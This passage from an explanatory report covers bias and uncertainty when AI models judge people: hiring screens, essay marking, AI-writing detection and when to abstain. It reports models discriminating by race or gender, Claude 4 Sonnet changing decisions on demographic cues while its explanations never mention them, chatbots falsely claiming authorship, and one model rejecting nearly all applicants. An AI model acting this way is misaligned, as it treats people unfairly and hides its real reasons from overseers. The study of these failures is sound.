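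The surrounding prompt can matter even more. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found almost no difference by race or gender with a simple screening prompt that included an instruction to avoid bias. They then added a real company's name and location, and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the racial gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11 in favour of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Women also gained an advantage over men, though usually a smaller one.

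Removing every phrase about diversity from Meta's page left the gaps about the same. Asking GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but it returned when the researchers added that only the top 10% of candidates should get an interview. (They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the top-10% test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone.) These results agree with Gao and colleagues about which group models now tend to favour, but the gaps are several times larger. Gao and colleagues' prompts also named the employer, so a company's name alone probably isn't enough to cause gaps this large.

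The models' reasoning didn't reveal the bias either. Karvonen and Marks found 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the demographic cue changed. Its written explanations contained ordinary comments about experience and fit, and none mentioned race or gender.

Roy and colleagues found little bias in the four open-weight models they tested. Surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that the constitution protects, had no statistically significant effect on scores or shortlisting. In a parallel test with first names associated with five racial and ethnic groups, three of the models showed no significant differences. The fourth, Nemotron-3-Ultra, showed 29 significant differences. For one orthopaedic surgeon's résumé, its median score was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names.

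Each of those comparisons set 40 names against 40 others, so the three clean results are evidence against a large difference in scores but only weak evidence against a gap of a point or two. The same models produced strong stereotypes when asked to invent people. Fewer than 1% of the names they made up for orthopaedic surgeons were female, compared with more than 90% for obstetricians and gynaecologists. Evidently a model can stereotype an occupation and still score résumés for it fairly evenly, so testing a model for stereotypes is a poor substitute for testing its decisions.

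### Unstable judgements that favour no group

A model can also react to names without favouring any group. In Gao and colleagues' test, Llama 3.1 8B made different decisions for the two names in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total. Based on the gap they report, roughly 2,180 of these pairs favoured the Black-coded name and 1,460 the White-coded one. If they had been evenly divided, McNemar's test would have shown no significant difference between the groups, but the decision would still have depended on the name in 15% of pairs.

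In *Bias in the Tails* (2026), Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues had four older models write nearly a million four-sentence résumé summaries, changing only the applicant's name. The first three sentences reported facts from the résumé, and the fourth assessed how well the applicant suited the job. The facts stayed largely the same whatever the name. The wording of the assessment usually did too, but with the three open models it occasionally changed a great deal. For one chief executive's résumé, the summary under one name credited the applicant with "the ability to direct staff", while under another it reported that the applicant had managed staff.

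The researchers then had two models score the applicants from 1 to 10. When the models read the résumés, some racial groups consistently scored higher than others. When the models read only the assessment sentence, the differences between groups nearly vanished, but individual scores became less stable. The table shows how often two versions of the same applicant, with different names, ended up on opposite sides of a pass mark of 6.

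| What the scoring model read | GPT-4o mini | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| The résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| The assessment sentence alone | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| The full summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

The assessment sentence was the least reliable of the three as a basis for a decision, although an audit that compared only group averages would have rated it the fairest. Full summaries did about as well as résumés overall, but were less stable when the assessment sentence had changed a lot.

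Most of this instability isn't specific to names. In between 72% and 88% of the cases where a new name greatly changed the assessment, running the same name again also changed it greatly. An employer can therefore find most of these cases, without knowing or guessing anyone's race, by running each résumé twice and sending those with different results to a person.

### Bias that removing names does not touch

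Language models may infer an applicant's race even from a résumé with no name on it. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added membership of an alumni network, either for a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or for Georgetown or Emory. When the prompt included details about Meta, the open models they tested favoured the applicants from the Black colleges. The gaps reached 7.6 points in this test and a related one with names. Suppressing the models' internal signal for race sharply reduced the gap, which suggests that they were inferring race from the college, not just its prestige or region.

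Dialect can have a similar effect. Keita and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hofmann and others in which models suggested less prestigious jobs for people who wrote in African American English. This kind of bias is harder to test than bias by name, because writing is sometimes part of what an employer needs to judge. A warehouse has no reason to care whether a cover letter uses standard grammar, but a newspaper hiring a copy editor does.

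Disability can count against an applicant even when it is mentioned as part of an achievement. In another study that Keita and colleagues cite, GPT-4 ranked a résumé lower after researchers added disability-related awards to it. An extra award should not weaken a résumé, so the lower ranking is a failure of validity. Relying on human employers instead would not avoid this bias. A review of nearly all the correspondence experiments published between 2005 and 2020 found that discrimination against disabled applicants was at least as severe as ethnic discrimination.

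In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) included disability and language in a demonstration audit of résumé-ranking software. None of their changes shifted the scores beyond the limits they had set, although two measures of ranking quality gave borderline results. The audit used only 100 invented candidates, and the researchers work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup. The software ranked candidates by how similar their résumés were to the job description, so the result is weak evidence about a chatbot that gives reasons and verdicts.

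Career gaps raise a different problem because they are real facts about a person's work history. Bertrand and Mullainathan treated fewer gaps as one mark of a stronger résumé, as many recruiters would. But people often have gaps because they were ill or caring for a child. One plaintiff's claim against Workday is based on this point. An applicant with six years' experience and a 14-month break still meets a five-year requirement. The break doesn't show that she is unreliable or that her skills have faded. It should count against her only if the job requires something recent, such as a current licence, and she lacks it.

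Models may also rate text more highly when they wrote it. If so, an applicant who polished a résumé with the same model that the employer uses could gain an advantage over one who wrote it alone or used a competing model. Yashwant and colleagues recommend using models from different families to write test résumés and to score them, and Castleman and colleagues took a similar precaution by using two résumé generators. This helps keep the bias from distorting an audit, but it doesn't protect real applicants, because the employer doesn't control which writing tool they use.

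### Bias in essay scoring

Names should be the easiest source of bias to remove from grading, since an exam board can replace them with candidate numbers. Writing style is much harder to remove because it is part of the essay itself. In the psychology assignments discussed in the previous section, the models' marks seemed to track features such as vocabulary and sentence structure more closely than the official marks did. This could put students who write in a second language at a disadvantage, although the results don't show that they lost marks.

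A paired test for essays has to keep the ideas the same while the language changes. A school could take 50 essays by second-language writers and have a teacher correct the grammar without changing the argument. A model would then mark both versions. If the rubric gives marks for standard English, the corrected version should earn more of those marks but the same marks for ideas. If the marks for ideas rise from 2 out of 4 to 3, the model is penalising the grammatical mistakes under ideas as well as under language.

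The same design can test whether dialect or polishing by a language model affects marks. A school can also use it on its own teachers, who may have the same weakness. The test is much less useful for a single combined mark, because nobody can tell which part of a change in the mark was legitimate. This is another reason to mark each criterion separately.

### Telling the model to be fair

An instruction to ignore race and gender is easy to add, and it worked in Karvonen and Marks' simple tests. But when they added realistic company details, gaps appeared that none of their four versions of the instruction, from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of principles, reliably prevented. Gerszberg and colleagues found that neither adding a statement about diversity, equity and inclusion nor asking models to explain their answers consistently reduced the gender gap. Asking for explanations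 also made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone, so a change meant to improve fairness can reduce every applicant's chances.

Telling a model that it is a fair-minded expert is no more dependable. Keita and colleagues' study told models to act as a senior HR expert who had formal training in ethics or fairness and used standard methods to set pay. With this role, the gender gap in salary fell for three models and rose for two. An employer may as well include a fairness instruction, but it should measure bias with its full prompt and never count the instruction as evidence of fairness.

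### Hiding identity

Removing names, titles and pronouns before a model reads a résumé is a better first step, because the model can't react to a name it never sees. This has to happen before any summarising. In Nghiem and colleagues' study, almost none of the summaries contained the applicant's first name, and none used gendered pronouns. The assessments still varied with the name, because the model that wrote them had seen it. Another model given only the summary would have received the altered assessment with nothing to show that the name had affected it.

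Colleges, clubs and descriptive phrases are harder to hide. Deleting them would also remove evidence, since running a society for Black engineers may be the applicant's best proof of leadership. A screener could replace the society's name with "a professional society" and keep the role and the number of members. This would still miss some clues to an applicant's group, and a program that rewrites résumés can introduce mistakes, so a deployer would need to compare a sample of the edited résumés with the originals.

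### Altering the model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the signal inside the model. As a model reads, it represents each token as a long list of numbers at every layer of its computation. The researchers ran it on texts that differed in race or gender and averaged the numbers for each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, a pattern of change in the numbers that tracks the trait. They then edited every new list so that its position along this direction was always halfway between the groups. In simplified notation:

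v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v is the original list, u is the direction (scaled to length 1), v · u is the list's position along it, and b is the midpoint. Suppose White-coded texts average 4 along the race direction and Black-coded texts average 2. The midpoint is 3, so the edit moves a résumé at 3.8 and one at 2.1 to 3, and leaves everything unrelated to that direction unchanged.

The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test and usually to below 1. It also worked on résumés where the only hint of race was a college, even though the researchers had built the edit from other material. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by 0.1 to 1.1 points for three of the four models and by 3.7 points for Gemma 3 12B.

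This is the strongest remedy of the three, but few requesters can use it because it requires access to the model's internals. An employer can apply it to an open-weight model that it runs itself, but normally only the developers of Claude or ChatGPT could apply it to those models. Karvonen and Marks tested only for bias between Black and White applicants and between men and women, mostly on résumés for IT jobs. An edit for race may not also remove bias against disabled people or second-language writers.

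### Equal treatment or equal outcomes

All these paired tests measure whether a judgement stays the same when only an irrelevant trait changes, a standard researchers call counterfactual fairness. A competing standard is that different groups should pass at similar rates. The two can conflict, and the choice between them affects what counts as a remedy.

Equal treatment is appealing because an applicant can reasonably object if a different name would have got her the interview. It also fits the legal ban on disparate treatment. Kline and colleagues point out that US law forbids employers to treat applicants differently by race whatever their motive, even if they believe average productivity differs by race. Gao and colleagues apply the principle to the newer bias in favour of Black and female applicants as well as the older bias against them, and reject both.

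The argument for equal outcomes is that résumés reflect past treatment as well as ability. If earlier employers rejected a woman because of her name, she has less experience to list, and a model that scores everyone's experience by the same standard will rate her lower. Equal treatment can also leave a harmful rule in place. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, all able to do the job, and the employer rejects anyone with a career gap of more than six months. If 30 of the women and 10 of the men have such a gap, the rule rejects three times as many women as men. A screener applying this rule would still pass a paired test, because changing the names would not change any of the decisions.

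Defenders of equal treatment can reply that groups of applicants sometimes differ in relevant qualifications. Forcing their pass rates to match would then mean rejecting some people while passing others with the same qualifications on paper. A compromise, which researchers call equal opportunity, requires only that qualified people from each group pass at the same rate. It is attractive in principle, but it depends on a reliable record of who was qualified, which employers rarely have.

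Kline and colleagues' results suggest that the newer models' preferences would be a poor correction for human discrimination. Discrimination was heavily concentrated in certain companies, so a small advantage at every employer that uses a particular model would often miss the people whom discrimination had harmed. The advantage would also vary with the wording of the prompt, and nobody would have decided to give it or told the applicants about it.

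A model judging one person should treat all applicants equally rather than adjust for differences in pass rates between groups. It usually can't see those rates, and it could only adjust for them by guessing each applicant's race or gender. The deployer can see the rates and should check them, because a large difference may expose a criterion that the job doesn't need. US regulators have long used the four-fifths rule as a rough threshold for such differences.

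The model can still question the criterion. If a recruiter asks it to reject everyone with an employment gap of more than six months, it should point out that the rule may exclude people who were ill or caring for children, and ask what the job requires. If the job requires up-to-date knowledge of tax law, the model can look for evidence of that in every résumé, including those with no gap.

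## When the evidence is missing or cannot answer the question

Some résumés for a job that requires up-to-date knowledge of tax law won't mention tax law at all. The model then has too little evidence to judge whether those applicants meet the requirement, and what it should do next depends on why the evidence is missing.

Often someone can easily supply what is missing, such as the date of the applicant's last tax course, and the model should ask for it. In other cases the record is full enough but comes from one person with an interest in the result, such as a landlord describing a quarrel with a tenant. The model can use the account if it states whose account it is and which parts the tenant might dispute. Some questions can't be settled by any amount of the kind of evidence supplied. For example, a teacher may send an essay and ask whether the student wrote it without AI, which the text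 alone can't show. The model should decline to infer an answer from the essay and suggest what other evidence would help.

### Why silence should not count against the judged person

The person being judged usually doesn't decide what goes into the record. If a manager took no notes in March, that doesn't mean her employees did worse work that month.

A fact's absence from a record is evidence against it only to the extent that the record would mention it if it were true. Suppose 80% of applicants hold the licence that a job requires. If 90% of licence holders mention it on their résumés, an applicant who doesn't mention it has about a 29% chance of holding one. If only half mention it, the chance is about 67%. A model usually can't tell from a single résumé how often licence holders leave it out.

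Leaving out the licence does lower the probability that an applicant has one, from 80% to 67%. But an employer that rejected everyone who left it out would turn away qualified people it could have identified with one email. The omission is stronger evidence if the application form asked for a licence number and the applicant left the box blank. Even then, the model should report that the box is blank and not assume that the applicant has or lacks a licence until somebody checks.

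### The Evidence Sufficiency and Decision Stability study

*When AI Should Not Decide* (Alsayed, 2026) sets out rules for automated job interviews that separate missing evidence from negative evidence. A language model checks an applicant's answer against three criteria and classifies the evidence on each as positive, negative or insufficient. Positive evidence demonstrates that the applicant meets the criterion, negative evidence explicitly demonstrates seriously deficient practice, and anything else is insufficient. For example, if the criterion is careful testing, a software engineer who describes testing a fix before release gives positive evidence, one who describes skipping the tests to save time gives negative evidence, and one who never mentions tests gives insufficient evidence.

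The model supports its findings with quotations, and a program checks that the quoted words really appear in the answer. The verdict then follows from fixed rules rather than a confidence threshold:

- If at least one criterion has verified negative evidence, do not advance the applicant.
- If all three criteria have verified positive evidence, advance the applicant.
- In every other case, defer.

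The full method adds a stability check. Each answer in the study has three wordings. If the three are equivalent in substance but don't all get the same definite verdict, the method defers all three.

The final test used 216 answers written by GPT-5.4 mini, a third meant to contain positive evidence, a third negative evidence and a third insufficient evidence. Alsayed compared four methods against reference verdicts that came largely from AI-assisted annotation. The simplest method scores each criterion from 1 to 4, advances answers that average 3 or more, rejects those that average 1.5 or less, and defers the rest.

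| Method | Coverage | Verdicts that disagreed with the reference | Answers deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 71.3% | 3 of 154 (1.9%) | 62 |
| Evidence classes | 92.6% | 9 of 200 (4.5%) | 16 |
| Evidence classes and quotation check | 90.3% | 8 of 195 (4.1%) | 21 |
| Full method, with stability check | 85.2% | 7 of 184 (3.8%) | 32 |

No method was best on both coverage and disagreement. Scoring alone disagreed with the reference least often, but it gave 46 fewer verdicts than the evidence classes did. It also gives a reviewer less information, because a middling average could mean either that the applicant answered poorly or that they left something out.

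The stability check deferred 11 extra answers, ten of which had agreed with the reference. Those ten came from five sets of wordings in which the method had advanced two versions and deferred the third. Deferring 11 answers at random would have caught about 0.5 disagreements on average, so catching one is little evidence that the check finds mistakes. The check did better in an earlier round of 216 answers, where 11 of its 26 extra deferrals had disagreed with the reference. Random deferral would have caught three or four on average.

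Seven of the nine disagreements under the evidence-class method involved answers that were meant to be insufficient. In six of those seven, the method advanced an applicant whom the reference did not. So the method usually erred by giving applicants credit for something they hadn't shown, which is unfair to competitors who had.

The study has serious limits. It has one author, the answers are synthetic, and the same family of models wrote the answers and produced most of the reference annotations. No occupational expert checked the references independently. The references deferred judgment on only 22 answers, although 72 were meant to be insufficient, so at least 50 of those 72 got a definite verdict. Either the answers contained more evidence than intended or the annotations went beyond the evidence. The low disagreement rates are therefore weak evidence that a model can recognise insufficient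 evidence. The three rules are still worth copying, because they require a screener to record what is missing separately from what is bad.

### Accounts from one side

Adding "maybe" to an answer does little to correct for a one-sided account. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) tested how models interpret ambiguous social situations described by one person. In 63 of 72 responses, the models hedged but still built the whole response around one interpretation. Someone who acts on such a response will probably do the same thing with or without the "maybe".

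A useful qualification changes what the answer says. Suppose the landlord writes that his tenant refused access for repairs three times, and asks whether to end the tenancy. The model should write that the landlord reports three refusals, not that the tenant refused three times. It can explain that the refusals would matter more if he gave proper notice each time and the tenant had no good reason to refuse. It can then ask for their messages to check part of his account.

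### Whether AI wrote an essay

In 2023, an agriculture instructor at Texas A&M University-Commerce copied his students' papers into ChatGPT and asked the chatbot whether it had written them, Inside Higher Ed reported. According to NBC News' *College instructor put on blast for accusing students of using ChatGPT* (2023), he told students that he had tested each paper twice and that the chatbot said it had written every one. He gave the students an "X", meaning incomplete, and warned that those who had used ChatGPT would get a zero.

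Texas A&M University-Commerce later said that nobody had failed the class or been barred from graduating over the issue. By then it had cleared several students, one had admitted using ChatGPT, and several others had chosen to do a new writing assignment. The instructor was right to suspect that somebody had used ChatGPT, but his test couldn't identify who because it gave the same answer for everyone. Running it twice showed that its results were consistent, not that they were accurate.

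A chatbot normally has no record of what it wrote for other users, so it can only guess from the style. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten models whether they had written particular texts. Each model had written a tenth of them, so always answering "no" would have been right 90% of the time, and no model beat that. Average accuracy was 82% for texts of about 100 words and 72% for texts of about 500. Some models, including Claude Sonnet 4, often claimed text that other models had written.

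Dedicated AI detectors can do much better. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran two commercial detectors on essays submitted to a US master's programme before ChatGPT was available. GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.8% of applicants, counting only its high-confidence "AI written" label, and Pangram wrongly flagged 0.3%. Also counting essays labelled "mixed" raised both rates. The researchers found no sign of a higher rate for international applicants.

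*Who Wrote This?* (2026) recounts a well-known 2023 experiment in which seven detectors did far worse, wrongly flagging an average of 61.3% of 91 essays by non-native English speakers. Some free detectors are still at least that bad. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 publicly available ones on academic texts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT, and found false-positive rates from 0% to 100%. Professional editing by humans raised one detector's rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%. A report that "an AI detector flagged it" therefore means little unless it names the detector.

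Even a good detector measures less than the teacher wants to know. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 642 abstracts of published papers. Neither flagged any original abstract from 2013 to 2015. After Gemini 3 Flash polished the abstracts' prose, the detectors flagged between 38% and 80% of them, depending on the detector and the period. But when the researchers put AI-written versions through a "humaniser", a program that disguises AI text, the detectors caught no more than about 4%. If the same holds for student essays, a student who has AI polish her own argument is more likely to be flagged than one who has AI write everything and then disguises it.

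Karr and colleagues also tried using GPT-5 Nano, a small general-purpose model, as a detector, which is the nearest recent equivalent of the Texas test. GPT-5 Nano wrongly flagged 46.7% of the abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Suppose 1,000 students each submit an essay, and AI wrote 50 of the essays. A detector that catches 45 of those and wrongly flags 0.8% of the rest will flag 53 students, 8 of them innocent. At GPT-5 Nano's error rates, it would flag about 476 students, about 444 of them innocent.

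Some students have successfully challenged accusations of AI use. In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), a New York court annulled a university's finding that a student had used AI. The judge found that the university had acted without a rational basis and hadn't substantially followed its own procedures, according to LCW's *Court rules that university must expunge record for student*. Newsday reports that the university defended Turnitin's detector as reliable and said the professor had also relied on his experience and the essay's content. *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* (Wallace, 2026) describes a Houston student who successfully appealed an F for alleged AI use.

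*Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) argues for using detectors responsibly rather than banning them, while accepting that all of them sometimes flag human writing and miss AI writing. That seems right for a detector with a known, low error rate, if a flag only leads the teacher to look further. A chatbot has no such error rate, so when a teacher asks whether AI wrote an essay, it should say that it can't tell from the text and not give a percentage. It can suggest that the teacher look at drafts and the document's revision history, and ask the student to explain the argument. It can also help check whether the cited sources exist, since an invented source is a fault regardless of who wrote the essay.

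### Whether models notice what is missing

Models are much better at spotting missing information when someone asks them to look for it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on ambiguous questions. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When given only the question, they typically answered it more than 95% of the time, and even the models most likely to ask for clarification did so only about 5% of the time. They asked even less when they were also given background passages. This is a concern for the manager's request, because a full page of notes may make a question look answerable even if the one fact that matters is missing.

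Newer systems have similar trouble. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) gave research agents, including GPT-5.4 with tools, requests that lacked key information. The agents most often went ahead without noticing the gap. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption instead of asking, which didn't reliably improve the answer. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) cites a fact-checking competition in which no system scored above 0.1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence.

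Models also underestimate how much they need to ask. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and other models on problems with missing facts. On logic problems, the models almost never mistook an incomplete problem for a complete one. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number of missing facts about four times as often as they overestimated it, and no model identified the right two in more than 40% of problems. In longer exchanges, the models often stopped asking too soon. A poor first question did little harm if the next one was good.

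None of these studies tested judgements about people, but they suggest a sensible procedure. A deployer can have the model list what is missing before it gives any verdict, then repeat the check after each reply. But a model told to look for gaps will find some that don't matter. Most of the models Su and Cardie tested were worse at recognising clear questions than ambiguous ones. The model should therefore ask a question only if the possible answers would lead to different judgements. For example, it should not ask whether an accountant took her last tax course in May or June unless the law changed in between.

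### The manager's dismissal request

The manager with five employees and a budget for four has sent incomplete notes. They come only from her, and even complete notes couldn't settle her question. Suppose they contain the following.

| Employee | What the notes show | What they omit |
|---|---|---|
| Amira | 41 customer cases closed from January to June | How difficult the cases were |
| Ben | 38 cases closed from January to June; "reliable" | How difficult the cases were |
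| Carla | 19 cases closed from January to June; "has slowed down" | Whether she was at work throughout |
| Dan | 17 cases closed since he started in April | What a new employee normally manages |
| Eva | Trains new staff; "difficult in meetings" | Any count of her cases; what happened in the meetings |

Dan closed 17 cases in three months, or 5.7 a month, which isn't far below Ben's 6.3. If Carla was on sick leave for three of the six months, her 19 cases come to 6.3 a month, the same as Ben's. A model that compared only the totals would miss this and pick Dan or Carla. Eva has no recorded total, but she may still have closed cases. The manager called her "difficult", and she might reply that she had objected to an impossible deadline.

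The model should tell the manager that the notes don't support a choice, point out these specific problems, and ask a few questions:

- Is the company cutting a role or responding to poor performance, and which work does it still need done?
- What dates and working hours does each person's record cover, and did any absences affect the figures?
- Are there comparable records for all five, including Eva's training work?
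- Have the employees seen these notes and had a chance to respond?
- Is HR or an employment lawyer involved?

The question about the role comes first because the answer could make the case counts irrelevant. If the company is about to stop hiring, for example, it may need less training and more casework. The model needs to know only which months to leave out of the comparison because of absences, and it shouldn't invite the manager to share medical details.

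If she returns with better records, the model can set out the evidence on each person under her criteria and mark what is still missing. It still shouldn't name anyone. Past performance can't determine which work the company should give up, and if the model named someone, she could make up her mind before hearing from the employees. Because she may choose by the raw totals anyway, showing her that Carla's figures may match Ben's does more to protect Carla than a bare refusal would.

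The model can also help with the budget. If all five earn the same, cutting everyone's hours and pay by a fifth would save one salary, although the employees might have to agree. The model can list other options, such as asking for volunteers to leave, and draft selection criteria based on the work that remains. It can prepare a form that collects the same information about everyone, with space for each employee's comments. If the manager replies that she just wants the model's gut feeling, the model should give the same answer, because she has added no evidence.

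## Deciding when to answer, hedge or abstain

Even a complete record can leave a model unsure. An applicant may describe a required qualification so vaguely that two recruiters would interpret it differently, and no further document would resolve the ambiguity. The model then has to choose between giving a verdict and passing the case to a person. The right choice depends on how likely a mistake is and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

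### Chow's rule

In 1970 the computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out that a recognition system should decline to classify something when the expected loss from an error exceeds the loss from a review. If a wrong verdict counts as a loss of 10 and a review as a loss of 1, the two are equal when the model is 90% sure. At 85% the expected loss from answering is 0.15 × 10 = 1.5, so the model should abstain. At 95% it is 0.5, so the model should answer.

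This version treats all errors alike, which rarely fits judgements of people. Suppose that wrongly rejecting a qualified applicant costs 10, wrongly advancing an unqualified one costs 2, and a review still costs 1. If p is the probability that the applicant is qualified, the expected costs are:

- Advance: 2 × (1 − p)
- Reject: 10 × p
- Refer: 1

Advancing has a lower expected loss than referring when 2 × (1 − p) is less than 1, which means p is above 0.5. Rejecting has a lower expected loss than referring when p is below 0.1. Between 0.1 and 0.5, the model should refer.

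| Probability of being qualified | Cost of advancing | Cost of rejecting | Cost of referring | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 1 | Reject |
| 0.30 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 1 | Refer |
| 0.80 | 0.4 | 8.0 | 1 | Advance |

The model therefore needs to be 90% sure that someone is unqualified before rejecting them, but only 50% sure that they are qualified before advancing them. The threshold for rejection is higher only because wrongly rejecting someone is treated as worse than wrongly advancing them. Alsayed's rules for interviews protect applicants in a similar way without using probabilities, because they never allow missing evidence to lead to a rejection.

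The favourable verdict needs the stricter threshold when wrongly approving someone is worse than wrongly rejecting them. Suppose wrongly licensing a pilot counts as a loss of 50, wrongly failing one as a loss of 5, and a review as a loss of 1. The model should then pass a candidate only if the probability that they are competent is above 98%, fail them if that probability is below 20%, and otherwise refer them for review.

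In the hiring example, referral is not worthwhile at any value of p once a review costs more than about 1.67. The policy with the lowest expected cost is then to advance everyone with p above 1/6 and reject the rest. The same policy applies when a deployer has no reviewers.

Chow's rule, as used here, assumes that the reviewer gets every case right. Research on learning to defer drops that assumption and trains a program to choose who should decide each case. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) gives one way to write the cost of sending a case to a particular decision-maker: a fixed charge for their time, plus a penalty if they get it wrong. Under this approach, a model's doubt isn't enough to justify a referral. If the model is 60% sure and the reviewer would also be right 60% of the time, referring the case adds expense and delay without making a correct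 decision more likely.

### Who should set the costs

The figures of 10, 2 and 1 are invented, and somebody has to choose the real ones. An employer notices when it wastes an interview on an unqualified applicant, but it never learns about the good applicant it turned away, so it may set the figure for a wrongful rejection too low. If it sets that figure at 1, then by the same arithmetic it should refer nobody and reject everyone whose probability of being qualified is below two thirds. An applicant at 0.6, who would advance under the original figures, would be rejected.

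The deployer should still set the costs, because it is responsible for the decisions and knows what a review costs. But it should write them down, explain them and let representatives of the people being judged, such as a union or a student body, challenge them. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) describes a small classifier that answers "yes", "no" or "to be decided". Its thresholds are kept outside the model, and the system is meant to log them with each decision. An auditor could then work out how many people a different threshold would have rejected.

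Users in a chat seldom tell a model how harmful each kind of mistake would be. The model can ask which mistake would be worse, and most users can answer that even if they could never put a number on the harm. If the model can't find out, it should require stronger evidence for the verdict that would harm the person being judged, unless a mistake in that person's favour would endanger others.

A hedge can replace a referral when the requester is qualified to review the case and will read the whole reply. For example, a teacher who is told that an essay earns 58 or 62, depending on how she reads one criterion, can choose the score herself. If a program will store only the number, the hedge is lost, so the model should refer the case, or return an error if the program can't accept a referral.

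### Coverage and the error rate

A selective classifier decides some cases and abstains on others. Researchers report its coverage alongside its selective error rate, the share of decided cases it gets wrong. The model in the first section decided 150 of 200 housing applications and got 6 of those wrong, so its selective error rate is 4%.

Neither figure means much alone, since a model can lower its error rate by deciding only easy cases and raise its coverage by guessing.

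Even the two together can hide a high error rate for one kind of verdict. Suppose the 150 decisions were 140 approvals, one of them wrong, and 10 refusals, five of them wrong. The overall error rate is still 4%, but half of the people the model refused should have been approved. A deployer therefore needs the error rate for each kind of verdict.

Two models with nearly the same accuracy can also need very different amounts of review. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 16 AI systems 750 cases, each with a clinical question to answer from a patient's records. GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5%. The researchers then looked for the least human review needed to bring the combined accuracy of model and reviewer to 76%. People had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, a difference of nearly 100 reviews per 1,000 cases. This is probably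 because Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong. A target of 76% would be very low for most decisions about people.

### Estimating the probability

All of this depends on a trustworthy p. There are several ways to get one, and each has a weakness.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Ask the model how sure it is | Most answers are close to the top of the scale |
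| Token probability | Read off the probability the model gave to "yes" or "no" | Often too high, and not every provider reveals it |
| Repeated runs | Run the case several times and count how often the verdicts agree | A model can make the same mistake every time |
| Several models | Give the case to different models and count how often they agree | Models share many of their errors |
| Conformal methods | Use cases with known answers to find a set of verdicts that contains the right one at a chosen rate | The known cases must resemble the new ones |

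A conformal method might return "B" for one essay and "B or C" for another, and the deployer would refer the second to a person. If the chosen rate is 90%, the set should contain the right grade for about 90% of essays overall. Accuracy may still be below 90% among the essays with only one grade in the set, which nobody will check.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. A tester sorts verdicts into groups by confidence. For each group, they find the gap between the average confidence and the share of verdicts that were right, then they average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If a model's average confidence in a group is 90% and 75% of its verdicts there are right, the gap is 15 percentage points.

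*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared three of these methods on seven open-weight models. The models decided whether students' answers in chemistry, elementary science and electronics met a point in the marking rubric. Stated confidence had the lowest calibration error (0.166), followed by agreement across five runs (0.229) and token probability (0.235).

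Even the best of these figures is poor. About 86% of the stated and token confidences were above 0.8, although the models were right only 70% to 78% of the time on average. The five runs agreed unanimously on 89.5% of answers, so unanimity was little evidence that an answer was correct.

The researchers also measured how well confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong verdict picked at random, a useless confidence score will be higher for the right one 50% of the time, and a perfect score 100% of the time. The averages ranged from 54% to 66%. A school that wanted at most 10% of automatic verdicts to be wrong could use the larger models' stated confidence to automate 31% of the elementary science verdicts on average, but less than 4% of the chemistry ones.

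Stated confidence isn't always the better measure. Corsi and colleagues found it uninformative for university essays. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) asked GPT-4 Turbo which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The model was right 72% of the time, and both its stated confidence and its token probabilities had calibration errors of about 0.22.

Newer and more specialised models have similar trouble. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reviews 28 papers on JEV and similar systems. JEV is the model from the shortlisting study that returns probabilities for preset answers. In one of the papers, its calibration error was 0.047 when the researchers pooled all their test sets, but 0.168 on the median test set. A pooled figure could mislead an employer that hires for 20 kinds of job in the same way, so the employer should check calibration for each job where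 it has enough cases.

### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

*Trust or Escalate* offers a way to choose a threshold without assuming that the model's confidence is well calibrated. The method needs a few hundred cases that people have already judged, and works as follows:

1. The model judges the same cases and gives a confidence for each.
2. Starting from a very high threshold, the tester counts how often the model and the people disagree on the cases above it.
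3. From that count, the tester calculates how high the true disagreement rate could plausibly be.
4. The tester lowers the threshold step by step and stops before this upper limit exceeds the target.

The third step allows for luck. If the model disagrees with people on 5 of 100 cases, the observed rate is 5%, but the upper limit at 90% confidence is about 9.1%, which meets a target of 10%. One disagreement in 20 is also 5%, but the upper limit is then about 18%, so 20 cases are too few to show that the threshold meets the target.

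In symbols, the guarantee is:

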